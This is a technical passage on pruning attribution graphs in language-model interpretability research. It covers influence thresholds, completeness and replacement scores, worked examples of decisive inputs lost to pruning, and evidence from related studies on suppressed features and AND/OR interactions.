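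The pseudocode needs two other corrections. It multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities on the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero. The description in the text is correct. The pseudocode also makes no exception for the output nodes, which have no influence on any other node, so the algorithm would rank them last and delete them. A working program has to keep them regardless of their score.

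The library *circuit-tracer* chooses the outputs before it builds the graph. By default, it uses the 10 most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Users can choose a different target, such as the difference between two logits.

The pseudocode ranks tokens and error nodes together with features, so pruning can remove error nodes too. Removing them makes a graph look tidier without explaining any more of the computation.

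The second step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It first recalculates the shares and influence scores on the smaller graph, then scores each edge as

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{ts} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

using the output's probability as its influence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

In the example with A, B, e1 and e2, the output's remaining inputs are 6 from A and 3 from B, so A's share rises from 60% to 67% and B's from 30% to 33%. The edge from A to the output scores 0.67, and the other four edges score 0.33 each. The top four account for only 83% of the total, so all five are kept. If the first step had also dropped e1, A would appear to get all its input from e2. Recalculating the shares hides how much input the first step removed, because the remaining inputs to each node always sum to 100%.

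### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, to measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at error nodes. It equals the chance that the random walk ends at a token.

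For a pruned graph, they count the missing nodes as errors. This gives the two versions of the example quite different scores:

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, e1, e2, e3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| A, B, e1, e2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| A, B, e2 | 0.79 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the output has lost 10% of its input, while A and B have lost nothing. With the output weighted at 1, completeness is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 1.9, or 0.95. In the third row, A has also lost half of its input. Completeness still counts the output's input from A as explained, but the replacement score excludes the part of A's input that can't be traced back to a token in the graph.

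The replacement score is therefore more sensitive to path length than the completeness score is. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a path with two steps has a 64% chance of reaching a token, and one with four steps has a 41% chance. Real graphs fit this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", once with a cross-layer transcoder and once with a separate transcoder for each layer. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 edges long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

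Researchers can also apply the scores to a hand-picked part of a graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports these scores for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B. Its automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published hand-made diagram uses only 21 features in five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. So a small set of features can account for most of the direct inputs to the nodes in the diagram while leaving out most of the complete paths from the prompt.

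Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure this for their own simplified diagrams, which often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. They leave a more principled way of reducing a graph to its interesting parts for later work.

Both scores can be computed without running the pruned graph as a model. They measure how much of the original graph's influence remains, so a high score can't show that the original influence values were correct.

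### The published thresholds

To show how much the threshold matters, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four levels:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from 70% to 80% adds 28 nodes and raises completeness by 0.12. Moving from 80% to 90% raises completeness by about the same amount but adds 82 nodes, and moving to 95% adds another 99 nodes for a gain of only 0.04. This explains the appeal of a threshold around 80%, although these figures come from only one prompt and the curve has no obvious cutoff. The default graph omits 181 nodes in the 95% graph. Each has a small score, but together they account for a sixth of the influence-weighted input.

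Pruning typically reduces the number of edges 500-fold, though this varies with prompt length, and the node threshold may account for more of the reduction than the edge threshold. Deleting a node also deletes every edge connected to it, so if the edges were spread evenly, removing nine-tenths of the nodes would remove about 99% of the edges. The 98% edge threshold would then need to reduce the rest only about fivefold. A lenient edge threshold therefore doesn't keep most edges in the graph.

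Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. The 80% figure therefore reflects how much people can read, not how many nodes the model needs. The edge threshold also varies. The command-line version of *circuit-tracer* defaults to 98%, while a code example in the paper that introduced the library uses 95%.

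### Features left out before the ranking

An earlier cut can remove a node before the algorithm ranks it at all. Because each feature needs its own backward pass, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graphs for longer prompts adaptively:

1. Find the inputs to the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating those whose inputs are still unknown as error nodes.
3. Find the inputs to the most influential of these nodes, and add them to the graph.
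4. Repeat the second and third steps until the graph reaches a chosen size.

The 7,500-feature limit in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* works this way, and *circuit-tracer* now uses the same limit by default. How much the limit excludes depends on the prompt and the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so the limit would cover every active feature on a prompt of about 32 tokens, but less than a third of them on a prompt of 100 tokens.

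The second step can underestimate a node's influence but not overestimate it, because it leaves out any path that runs through a node whose inputs are still unknown. In the worked example, suppose the budget allows backward passes from the output, A and B, but not from C. The algorithm never finds the edge from e3 to C, so e3 scores zero instead of 0.1. Raising the pruning threshold afterwards could bring back C, but not its connection to e3. A feature is most at risk of being underestimated if its influence is spread over many weak intermediate nodes, none of which ranks high enough for the algorithm to trace its inputs.

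*DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in image-generating models, shows this loss in its graphs. Each graph starts from a single feature instead of a model's output and uses up to 1,000 backward passes, in batches of 50. When the method doesn't trace a feature's inputs, it adds that feature's contribution to a separate "truncation-error" node. A researcher can therefore tell whether a gap comes from too few backward passes or from a transcoder that reconstructs the model poorly.

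The researchers also tested different budgets on 30 target features. Increasing the budget from 500 to 1,500 passes enlarged the pruned graphs from 317 nodes to 652, but raised the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effects only from 0.66 to 0.69. They concluded that larger budgets bring little benefit. However, the test used only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it provides little evidence about the weaker features that a small budget excludes.

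### How much attribution pruning removes

The original algorithm doesn't record how much of each node's input it has deleted. *DifFRACT* tracks this by checking the sum of the contributions to each feature's input. Before pruning, they should add up exactly to that input, so any shortfall afterwards is the amount deleted.

*DifFRACT* changes the pruning rule by applying the 80% and 98% thresholds separately to the text and image streams. In image-generating models of this kind, text features are concentrated in the early layers and image features dominate the deep ones. A single ranking could therefore delete all the features of one stream in some layers. *DifFRACT* also never prunes error nodes, because without them a reader could not distinguish what the transcoder failed to explain from what the researcher chose to delete.

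The researchers measured the result for 86 target features. They divided the input to each target, apart from a constant term, into five parts:

| Average share of the target's input | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the pruned graph | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Original text or image input | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions below a minimum size | 0.7% | 7.5% |
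| Lost to pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Pruning kept less than half of the nodes and about a tenth of the edges, but it removed only about 5% of the input on average. For image targets, error nodes accounted for a much larger gap than pruning did.

The 5% figure counts only edges directly into the target. In the worked example, deleting C would count as a 10% loss because it supplies 1 of the output's 10 units of input. Deleting e1 as well would leave the figure at 10%, even though half of A's input would then be unexplained. The shares also keep their signs, so deleting contributions of 2 and −2 would count as no loss. On some targets, pruning even brought the sum closer to the correct value, which the researchers rightly call an artefact of the measure. A low figure therefore means that the graph still accounts for most of the target's net input, though paths further back may be missing.

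### Other pruning rules

Later studies have also changed which nodes or edges are ranked against one another. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to find the features that store a fact, in order to edit it. It computes $B$ with a similar formula but applies the cumulative threshold separately to the sources of each target node, instead of ranking everything by its influence on the output. It then deletes any node that no longer contributes to another. A feature with little influence on the output can therefore keep its main inputs, as long as it still contributes to another node.

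*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes the edges between each pair of layers separately, because the typical size of the scores differs from layer to layer. It keeps either the edges whose scores are above a fixed size or those that make up a chosen share of the pair's total. It then discards everything that is no longer connected to the target. This step could remove strong edges if a weak edge further along their path had already been pruned.

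These local rules protect nodes that a single ranking would delete because their part of the model has low scores overall. They are less useful for the path from e3 in the worked example. C supplies only 10% of the output's input, so Liu and colleagues' rule would also delete C with an 80% cut on the output's sources.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addresses the arbitrariness of thresholds by pruning the same graph under several settings and recording how often each edge survives. One analysis used three settings, ranging from 60% of node influence and 95% of edge influence to 90% of node influence and 99% of edge influence. Only 2.5% of the edges appeared in all three graphs, and about 73% appeared only with the most lenient setting. With nine settings that combined strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds and vice versa, pairs of graphs from Gemma-2-2B shared on average a third of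 the edges found in either graph.

Parekh proposes treating the edges that survive every setting as the core of the circuit, those in at least half of the graphs as possible alternatives, and the rest as noise. This is a useful check on whether a published path depends on one particular threshold, and it adds only about 5% to the time it takes to build the graph. But an edge counts as core only if it passes the strictest node and edge thresholds, so the procedure mostly selects for high influence again. With 25 settings, the average influence of edges that survived all of them was about 70 times that of edges that survived only one.

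It is therefore misleading to call the edges that rarely survive "noise". In the worked example, node thresholds of 60%, 80% and 90% would all delete C, so its edge to the output wouldn't appear in any of the graphs. The edge is still an exact part of the output's input on that prompt, and its absence shows only that C has a low rank.

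## When a small influence score hides a decisive input

An influence score doesn't measure how close the model came to a different answer. A node that supplies 7% of an output's input gets the same score whether that output leads the alternatives by a wide margin or a very narrow one. Losing that 7% could change the answer only if the margin is very narrow.

### Share of the input and effect of removal

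Influence measures a node's share of the output's input, while decision-relevance depends on whether removing the node would change the most likely token.

The difference is easiest to see for nodes that feed the output directly. Let $m$ be the lead, the top token's logit minus that of its closest rival, and let $c_s$ be the amount that node $s$ adds to this lead. If contributions simply add up, removing $s$ leaves a lead of $m - c_s$, so the rival wins if

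$$c_s > m$$

In a graph traced from the same lead, the node's influence is $|c_s|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. This formula includes neither the lead nor the contribution's sign.

By default, researchers trace a graph from each candidate's logit, not from the difference between two candidates' logits. A feature's influence can then differ even more from its effect on which candidate is ahead. For example, a feature for state capitals might add 5 to the logits of both "Austin" and "Sacramento". It would have a lot of influence on both outputs, but removing it wouldn't change which is ahead.

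Decision-relevance also depends on the kind of ablation. If a feature adds 2 to the lead on every prompt of a certain type, setting it to zero lowers the lead by 2, while setting it to its average over those prompts leaves the lead unchanged. The definition also assumes that the model outputs its most likely token. If the model instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, removing a decision-relevant node changes the odds but doesn't determine which token is output. With a single rival, for example, a drop in the lead from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the token's chance from 62% to 38%.

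### A lead of half a logit

Suppose a token leads its only serious rival by 0.5, and this lead is the sum of three direct contributions:

| Contribution | Share of absolute total | Lead without it | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.5 | 48% | +7.0 | No |
| +6 | 44% | −5.5 | Yes |
| +1 | 7% | −0.5 | Yes |

The largest contribution is the only one whose removal leaves the answer unchanged, because it favours the rival. The smallest is decisive.

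The contributions of −6.5 and +6 together make up 92.6% of the absolute total. If the algorithm keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, it drops the +1 at an 80% threshold and keeps it at 95%, the default for selecting features in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues stops one node earlier, so it would drop the +1 even at 95% and keep only the −6.5 at 80%.

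The two contributions that survive the 80% cut under the first rule add up to −0.5, so the pruned graph shows a net push towards the answer the model did not give. The influence scores alone don't show this, but a reader can detect it without rerunning the model by adding up the remaining signed contributions and comparing the total with the actual lead.

An input can be decisive if its share of the absolute total is greater than the lead divided by that total, which is 0.5/13.5, or 3.7%, in this example. If the discarded contributions have a combined share below this ratio, pruning them can't change the answer. A threshold that keeps 80% of the direct contributions discards at most 20% of the total, so it is safe whenever the lead exceeds a fifth of the total. In a real graph, however, the threshold also applies to nodes further back, so pruning can remove more than a fifth of the output's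 direct input.

The size of an error in an estimate also matters relative to the lead, as with head L4H11. When an attribution-patching estimate is close to zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the bound on its absolute error, which a researcher can compare directly with the lead.

### An input that switches a feature off

In the margin example, the graph gets the size of every contribution right. But as the earlier case of a feature with a threshold of 6 showed, the size itself can mislead when a feature is close to switching off. The transcoder features of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, with a threshold $\theta$:

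$$a = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and a pre-activation $h$ of 1.05. One of its inputs contributes 0.1, which is 9.5% of the total if all the contributions are positive. Removing that input lowers $h$ to 0.95 and switches the feature off. The activation falls by 1.05, more than ten times the 0.1 that the graph attributes to the input.

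This error also affects the estimated change in the answer's lead. If the feature adds 0.5 to the lead for each unit of activation, then according to the graph, removing the input would reduce the lead by 0.05. The actual reduction is 0.525, enough to reverse a lead of 0.5. *DifFRACT* states that interactions between features are linear only under the assumption that the set of active features stays the same, which fails here.

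Rescaling the shares wouldn't fix this, because shares have to add up to 100%, while the effects of removing inputs one at a time can add up to more than the feature's activation. Suppose the same feature receives ten inputs of 0.1 and one of 0.05. Removing any one of the ten switches the feature off, so each has an effect of 1.05, and the ten effects add up to 10.5, ten times the feature's activation.

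The problem only affects features that are barely active. If the pre-activation were 5, removing an input of 0.1 would lower the activation by exactly 0.1. A graph could therefore flag the risky cases by listing how far each feature is above its threshold, since removing any input larger than that distance can switch the feature off.

The sudden drop is also a property of the transcoder. Neurons in the original model usually have smooth activation functions, so removing the same input may cause a gradual change there. The example shows that an edge can poorly predict how the local replacement model behaves, but an experiment on the original model is needed to test whether the effect is as large there.

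### Many small contributions

Sometimes the answer depends on many discarded nodes together, even though no single one is decisive. Suppose the contributions to a lead are −5, +4 and thirty of +0.05 each. The thirty add up to 1.5, so the lead is again 0.5. Each of the thirty makes up less than half a percent of the absolute total. Removing one lowers the lead only to 0.45, but removing any eleven reverses the answer.

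An 80% threshold drops all 30 small contributions, and the two that remain add up to −1. A 95% threshold keeps 20 of the small ones, which brings the total to zero. A 98% threshold keeps 26 of them, and the total is then 0.3 in favour of the right answer.

This example depends on the small contributions all having the same sign. If their signs were random, their sum would typically be around 0.27 in either direction, and dropping them would usually not change the answer. So a long tail of weak nodes matters most when the nodes share a bias, such as a slight one toward the more frequent word.

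Transcoders tend to spread one role over several features, and Ameisen and colleagues often regard each feature as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism. In the acronym example, the group for writing D in the first position had six features, and the group for writing A in the second position had one. Suppressing the single A feature at a steering strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required a strength of −5. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change a prediction. On such prompts, few features are decisive alone, so omitting any one of them is less of a concern than omitting many.

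### How much of a model the answer needs

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's computation one can delete before its output changes. They counted each attention head's transfer from one token position to another, each MLP output, and each residual connection as an edge. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million such edges on a 100-token input.

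Their method works backward from the final position in the last layer. It scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything entering the same node, and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge connected to the part already selected. When the selection reaches a chosen size, they set every other edge to zero and compare the resulting probabilities with the full model's. They did this at 26 sizes for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 5,000 Wikipedia passages.

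About 0.1% of the edges were typically enough to recover the model's most likely token. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and getting beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. The smallest useful selections were mainly edges in early layers. As selections grew, the added edges came increasingly from attention in later layers.

The top token usually survives drastic pruning, which helps anyone who wants a small graph. Kervadec and colleagues also did the reverse and deleted only the selected MLP and attention edges. As the selection grew, the output soon became badly wrong, so these edges are necessary as well as sufficient. They had no guarantee of finding the best selection, so an even smaller one could be adequate.

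But close decisions are most at risk in the slow phase. The edges added then change the probabilities only slightly, but a slight change can be enough to alter which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Some evidence suggests that difficult predictions need more of the graph. In all ten models, the amount required rose with the model's uncertainty, though the correlations were modest, averaging 0.22. It was also higher for rare words. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to how close the top tokens are. Kervadec and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is lower for an even split between two tokens than for a prediction spread over hundreds, even if one of those hundreds is far more probable than the rest.

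The answer also depends heavily on how one ranks the edges. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, suggested that models use most of their graph. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the selection grew, and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the team reported recovering the top token with selections averaging 30% of the edges. The later figure is 300 times smaller. One difference is that the earlier method ranked edges by raw size instead of by their share of a node's input. Vectors tend to get larger in later layers, so ranking by raw size probably undervalued the early edges that turned out to be essential.

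Influence scores also use shares of each node's input, so the later result is more relevant. But they multiply those shares along a whole path and apply to transcoder features, so the 0.1% figure doesn't translate into a pruning threshold. *Sparse or Dense?* also warns that the highest-scoring edges are often not sufficient to reproduce the output, and this warning applies to influence scores too.

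### The argument against a fixed threshold

The case that pruning drops decisive paths has five steps:

1. The model's answer depends on which logit is highest.
2. Contributions for and against an answer partly cancel, so the lead is often small compared with the contributions.
3. Pruning ranks nodes by unsigned share and takes no account of the lead.
4. Pruning can therefore discard a node that contributes more than the lead.
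5. This happens in real graphs often enough to mislead people.

Steps 1 and 3 are true by definition, at least when the model outputs its top token. Step 4 follows from the arithmetic in the margin example if the rest of the model doesn't compensate for the loss.

The other two steps are claims about how often something happens, so worked examples can't establish them. Anyone with an unpruned graph could check step 2 by dividing the lead by the sum of the absolute values of its direct contributions. Ameisen and colleagues report graph statistics such as average path length, completeness and replacement scores, but not this ratio.

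Step 5 requires both small leads and decisive nodes that fall below the cut, but when a decision is close, many large nodes are decisive too. In the margin example, the answer depends on both the +6 and the +1, so a reader who sees only the +6 still learns something true about why the model gave its answer. Omitting a small input does the most damage when that input distinguishes the prompt from a similar one with a different answer. If the +6 and −6.5 appear on both prompts, a graph without the +1 leaves out the reason the answers differ.

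### Evidence that influence tracks real effects

The best evidence against step 5 comes from two experiments in which Ameisen and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of ablation.

In the experiment on outputs, the researchers ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without that feature. They calculated how well three scores predicted this effect: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence along all paths. Influence was the best predictor and activation the worst. This supports counting indirect paths, which a ranking by direct edges would ignore.

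The other experiment tested effects between features, again averaging over 20 prompts. The researchers ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the change in every later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the size of this change. Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

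In scatter plots for three example prompts, relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect. Relatively few had low influence and a large effect, which matters more for pruning. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that influence is a fairly good proxy for real effects in the model.

In the threshold example, an input supplies only 9.5% of a feature's pre-activation, but removing it switches the feature off completely. The plots would show this as a pair with low influence and a large effect, and they should contain many such pairs if these cases were common. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that barely active features don't often cause errors this large, at least on those three prompts.

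However, the correlation is partly built into the method. To ablate a feature, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at altered values over a chosen range of layers and let the model respond only after that range. They point out that when attention is frozen, this almost guarantees that a direct connection in the graph will have the predicted effect. A better test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. A correlation that pools direct and indirect connections will be higher than one for indirect connections alone.

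### What an average can miss

The margin example is harder to rule out with this kind of evidence because influence and effect match. The +1 has a small share, and removing it has a small effect. It is decisive only because the lead is even smaller. Pruning would drop this input even if influence perfectly predicted the size of every ablation effect.

The KL divergence shows this clearly. With two candidate tokens, and weighting by the original probabilities, removing each contribution gives:

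| Contribution removed | KL divergence | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| −6.5 | 1.98 | No |
| +6 | 2.76 | Yes |
| +1 | 0.12 | Yes |

A researcher who ranked nodes by this measure would put the +1 last, as influence does, and would conclude that the two measures agree. The −6.5 has 16 times the effect of the +1 but doesn't change the answer. Taking absolute values causes a similar loss in the experiment on pairs of features, because it treats a change that helps the leading token the same as one that hurts it.

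A correlation over thousands of nodes also barely changes when a single node is badly misranked. Suppose influence ranks 1,000 nodes exactly in order of their true effects, except that it puts the node with the largest effect last. The Spearman correlation falls only from 1 to 0.994. The actual correlation of 0.72 allows for many errors. Most are probably harmless swaps among weak nodes, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether any involve a node that decides the answer.

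Finally, 20 prompts are too few to reliably detect a rare problem. If 5% of prompts had a hidden decisive input, a random sample of 20 would contain no such prompt 36% of the time. Finding none in 20 random prompts would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to 14%.

So the experiments support using influence to find the main contributors to a typical output. They provide much less evidence about close decisions, which are rare among the cases averaged and depend on small differences.

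### Measurements of discarded parts

A few experiments test discarded parts more directly, though none uses the standard pruning of an attribution graph. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) pruned cross-layer transcoder features in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the active features at each token position by attribution patching, kept a fixed number, and compared the resulting output with the original model's.

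Much of their evidence suggests that discarded features are unimportant. On indirect-object identification, the top 100 features brought the output as close to the original as about 4,000 randomly chosen active features did. When they patched features one at a time, on average only about 255 in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect.

Features that have no effect alone can still matter together. Chen and colleagues selected features both by the exact effect of each feature alone and by gradient estimates. In Llama, going from 100 to 200 features lowered the KL divergence only from 1.24 to 1.22 with the exact effects, but from 1.13 to 0.85 with the gradient estimates. The gradient-based selection must include features that the single-feature tests ranked as weak or useless.

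The top 200 features also recovered only 43% of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and original prompts in Llama, and 55% in Gemma. If the corrupted prompts exactly reverse the model's preference, recovering less than 50% means that the pruned model still prefers the wrong name on average. In that case, the features outside the top 200 would be decisive as a group in Llama.

Chen and colleagues tested whether features near the cut-off had more effect in combination with features already selected. One of these, which responds to words beginning with J, had just missed selection. Together with a feature for given names, it had a larger effect than the two had separately. With a budget of 50, reconsidering such features lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma, but it made almost no difference with a budget of 400 or more. A strict cut-off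 therefore loses some useful features just below it, a problem that a more lenient cut-off mostly avoids.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into thousands of simple pieces, called subcomponents, and looked for the ones responsible for particular predictions. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When only six subcomponents are kept, the probability rises to 0.895.

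The other subcomponents can still strongly affect the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the six and searched for the combination of full and partial removals among the rest that did the most harm. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they required the kept set to withstand such removals, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the worst case still lowered the probability to 0.443.

Removing everything else at once also removes whatever promotes rival words, so nothing is needed to suppress them. If some of the parts that promote rivals stay in place, the parts that suppress those rivals become essential. The rise from 0.586 to 0.895 also supports step 2 of the argument, since it means the rest of the model was, on balance, making "her" less likely. The rise may overstate the usual amount of cancellation, because the pruning procedure searched for a set that made "her" likely.

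The six subcomponents are almost exactly the ones with the strongest attributions along the two main paths in the larger graph. Keeping only the top of an attribution ranking would probably have produced a similar set, and would have missed the same suppressing parts.

A second prompt gives a simpler example that doesn't require searching for the worst combination. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the full model lowers this to 0.015, and a different token becomes the most likely. If everything outside the selected subcomponents is removed first, removing the same group leaves the probability at almost 1. A test on the isolated circuit therefore misses a group that affects the full model's decision.

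Some parts of the larger selection matter less. For the same prompt, removing all but one of the selected attention outputs in layer 3 lowers the probability only to 0.498. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 67 million parameters, and the worst-case removals may create internal states that no real prompt would produce. These results are experimental evidence that a small, convincing circuit can omit decisive parts, but they don't measure how often an 80% influence threshold omits them.

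Ameisen and colleagues came close to making that measurement when they removed every feature on 20 prompts. The missing step is to count how many features below the cut changed the top token when removed, and to compare prompts where the top token had a large lead with prompts where its lead was small. If the sample included enough prompts with small leads, this would test step 5 for single features. Testing diffuse contributions would require another experiment that removes the discarded features in groups.

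## Suppressed features, backups and joint effects

A ranking of features would leave out information even if every score were accurate. It covers only active features, usually ignores the direction of their effects, and gives each feature a single number even when its effect depends on what else is present.

### Features that stay silent

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Basketball". When the name is the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", it outputs an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of such a person. Ameisen and colleagues trace the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chat prompts in general turn this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for known people and known answers suppress the group. The answer "Basketball" therefore depends partly on the "can't answer" features staying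 off.

An attribution graph doesn't show the effect of suppressing a feature, because an edge is the source feature's activation times a weight, and a silent feature's activation is zero. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +5 from chat features and −8 from Michael Jordan features. Its pre-activation is −3, which is below the threshold, so it stays off. If it were on, it would add 0.6 per unit of activation to the logit for "I", the first word of the apology. On this prompt it adds 0 × 0.6 = 0, so the graph leaves it out.

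The graph also omits the −8 input, because edges lead only to active features and outputs. If "Basketball" leads "I" by 2, removing that input would change the answer to the apology, because the feature's activation would rise to 5 and add 3 to the logit for "I". The Jordan features may still appear in the graph because they also promote basketball, but the graph wouldn't show that they suppress this feature. Raising the pruning threshold to keep more nodes wouldn't help, because the unpruned graph doesn't contain the edge either.

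Attribution patching can find this cause only from the Batkin prompt. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" feature is well below its threshold, so the gradient through it is zero. On the Batkin prompt, the feature is active at 5, and the estimated effect of inserting the −8 is −8 × 0.6 = −4.8. The true effect is −3 because the activation can't fall below zero, but the estimate is still large enough to notice.

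Ameisen and colleagues also recommend comparing paired prompts. They paired prompts containing a known name with prompts containing an unknown one, and looked for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher can add such a feature to the graph for the prompt where it is inactive. Its pre-activation is still the sum of its inputs, so the researcher can trace which inputs suppress it. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and features for known entities and known answers inhibited them.

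Interventions mostly supported this explanation. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But these changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and turning on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, so the circuit is probably incomplete. *Do I Know This Entity?* provides separate evidence from sparse autoencoders, which revealed directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

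The same circuit may explain some false answers. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Apparently, Karpathy's name had activated these features even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

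Paired prompts work only if the researcher can guess which contrast matters. The largest transcoder for this model has 30 million features, nearly all of them inactive on any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would turn on. This search would find the "can't answer" feature in the example. But if two separate groups of features each contributed −8, removing one group would leave the feature's pre-activation at −3, and the search would miss the feature.

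Statistics over many prompts can also hide suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found many strong connections between features that are never active together, and most of these connections seem to have no effect. To filter them out, they weighted each connection by how often its two features are active together. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it, so this filter also removes the strongest cases of suppression.

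### What an unsigned score hides

Active features that oppose an output do appear in the graph, but their influence scores don't show the direction of their effect. In the 18-layer model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Both kinds of edge favor "basketball" over "football". The features' influence scores would be the same if both were positive.

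It is harder to tell the direction of an indirect effect. Suppose a source supplies half of an intermediate feature's input, and that feature supplies 40% of the output's input, both measured in absolute terms:

| Source's effect on the intermediate feature | Feature's effect on the output | Influence along the path | Source's effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes | Promotes | 0.2 | Raises it |
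| Promotes | Suppresses | 0.2 | Lowers it |
| Suppresses | Suppresses | 0.2 | Raises it |

A source with paths of the first two kinds has an influence of 0.4, although the two effects may cancel. Cancellation can make a gradient estimate too small, but here it makes the influence score too large. The source would probably survive pruning, and a reader might mistake it for a main cause of the answer.

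The published diagrams do show the signs of individual edges, so a reader can work out a path's direction by multiplying the signs along it. Doing this for a whole graph is impractical, since Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of edges. Pruning may also delete one of two opposing paths and keep the other, in which case the remaining signs give the wrong idea of the source's overall effect. (The published pseudocode even passes the unsigned shares on to the pruned graph, so the working program presumably restores the original weights.)

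Grouping features creates a similar risk. A group based on topic alone could merge features that promote basketball with features that suppress it. Ameisen and colleagues generally try to combine only features that affect later nodes in the same direction.

Another option is to set negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. For inputs of +6, −3 and +1, this changes the shares from 60%, 30% and 10% to 86%, 0% and 14%. The ranking would then list only nodes that support the answer, which is easier to interpret. However, a node that acts only through negative edges would score zero, even if it helps the answer by suppressing something that opposes it.

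### Either cause, or both

Signed scores would still not be enough when causes combine. Suppose an output depends on two inputs, A and B. It may need both (an AND case), or either may be enough (an OR case).

| Inputs present | Output if both are needed (AND) | Output if either is sufficient (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs are present at the start. In the AND case, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both. In the OR case, removing either one alone has no effect. A researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters, although removing both eliminates the output.

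If both inputs are instead removed and then restored one at a time, either one restores the output in the OR case, but neither does so alone in the AND case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the corresponding result for circuit discovery. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run can't recover every input to an OR gate, and inserting clean activations into a corrupted run can't recover every input to an AND gate. Inputs whose effects simply add up can be recovered either way. Most methods insert corrupted activations into a clean run, so they tend to miss alternative inputs to OR gates.

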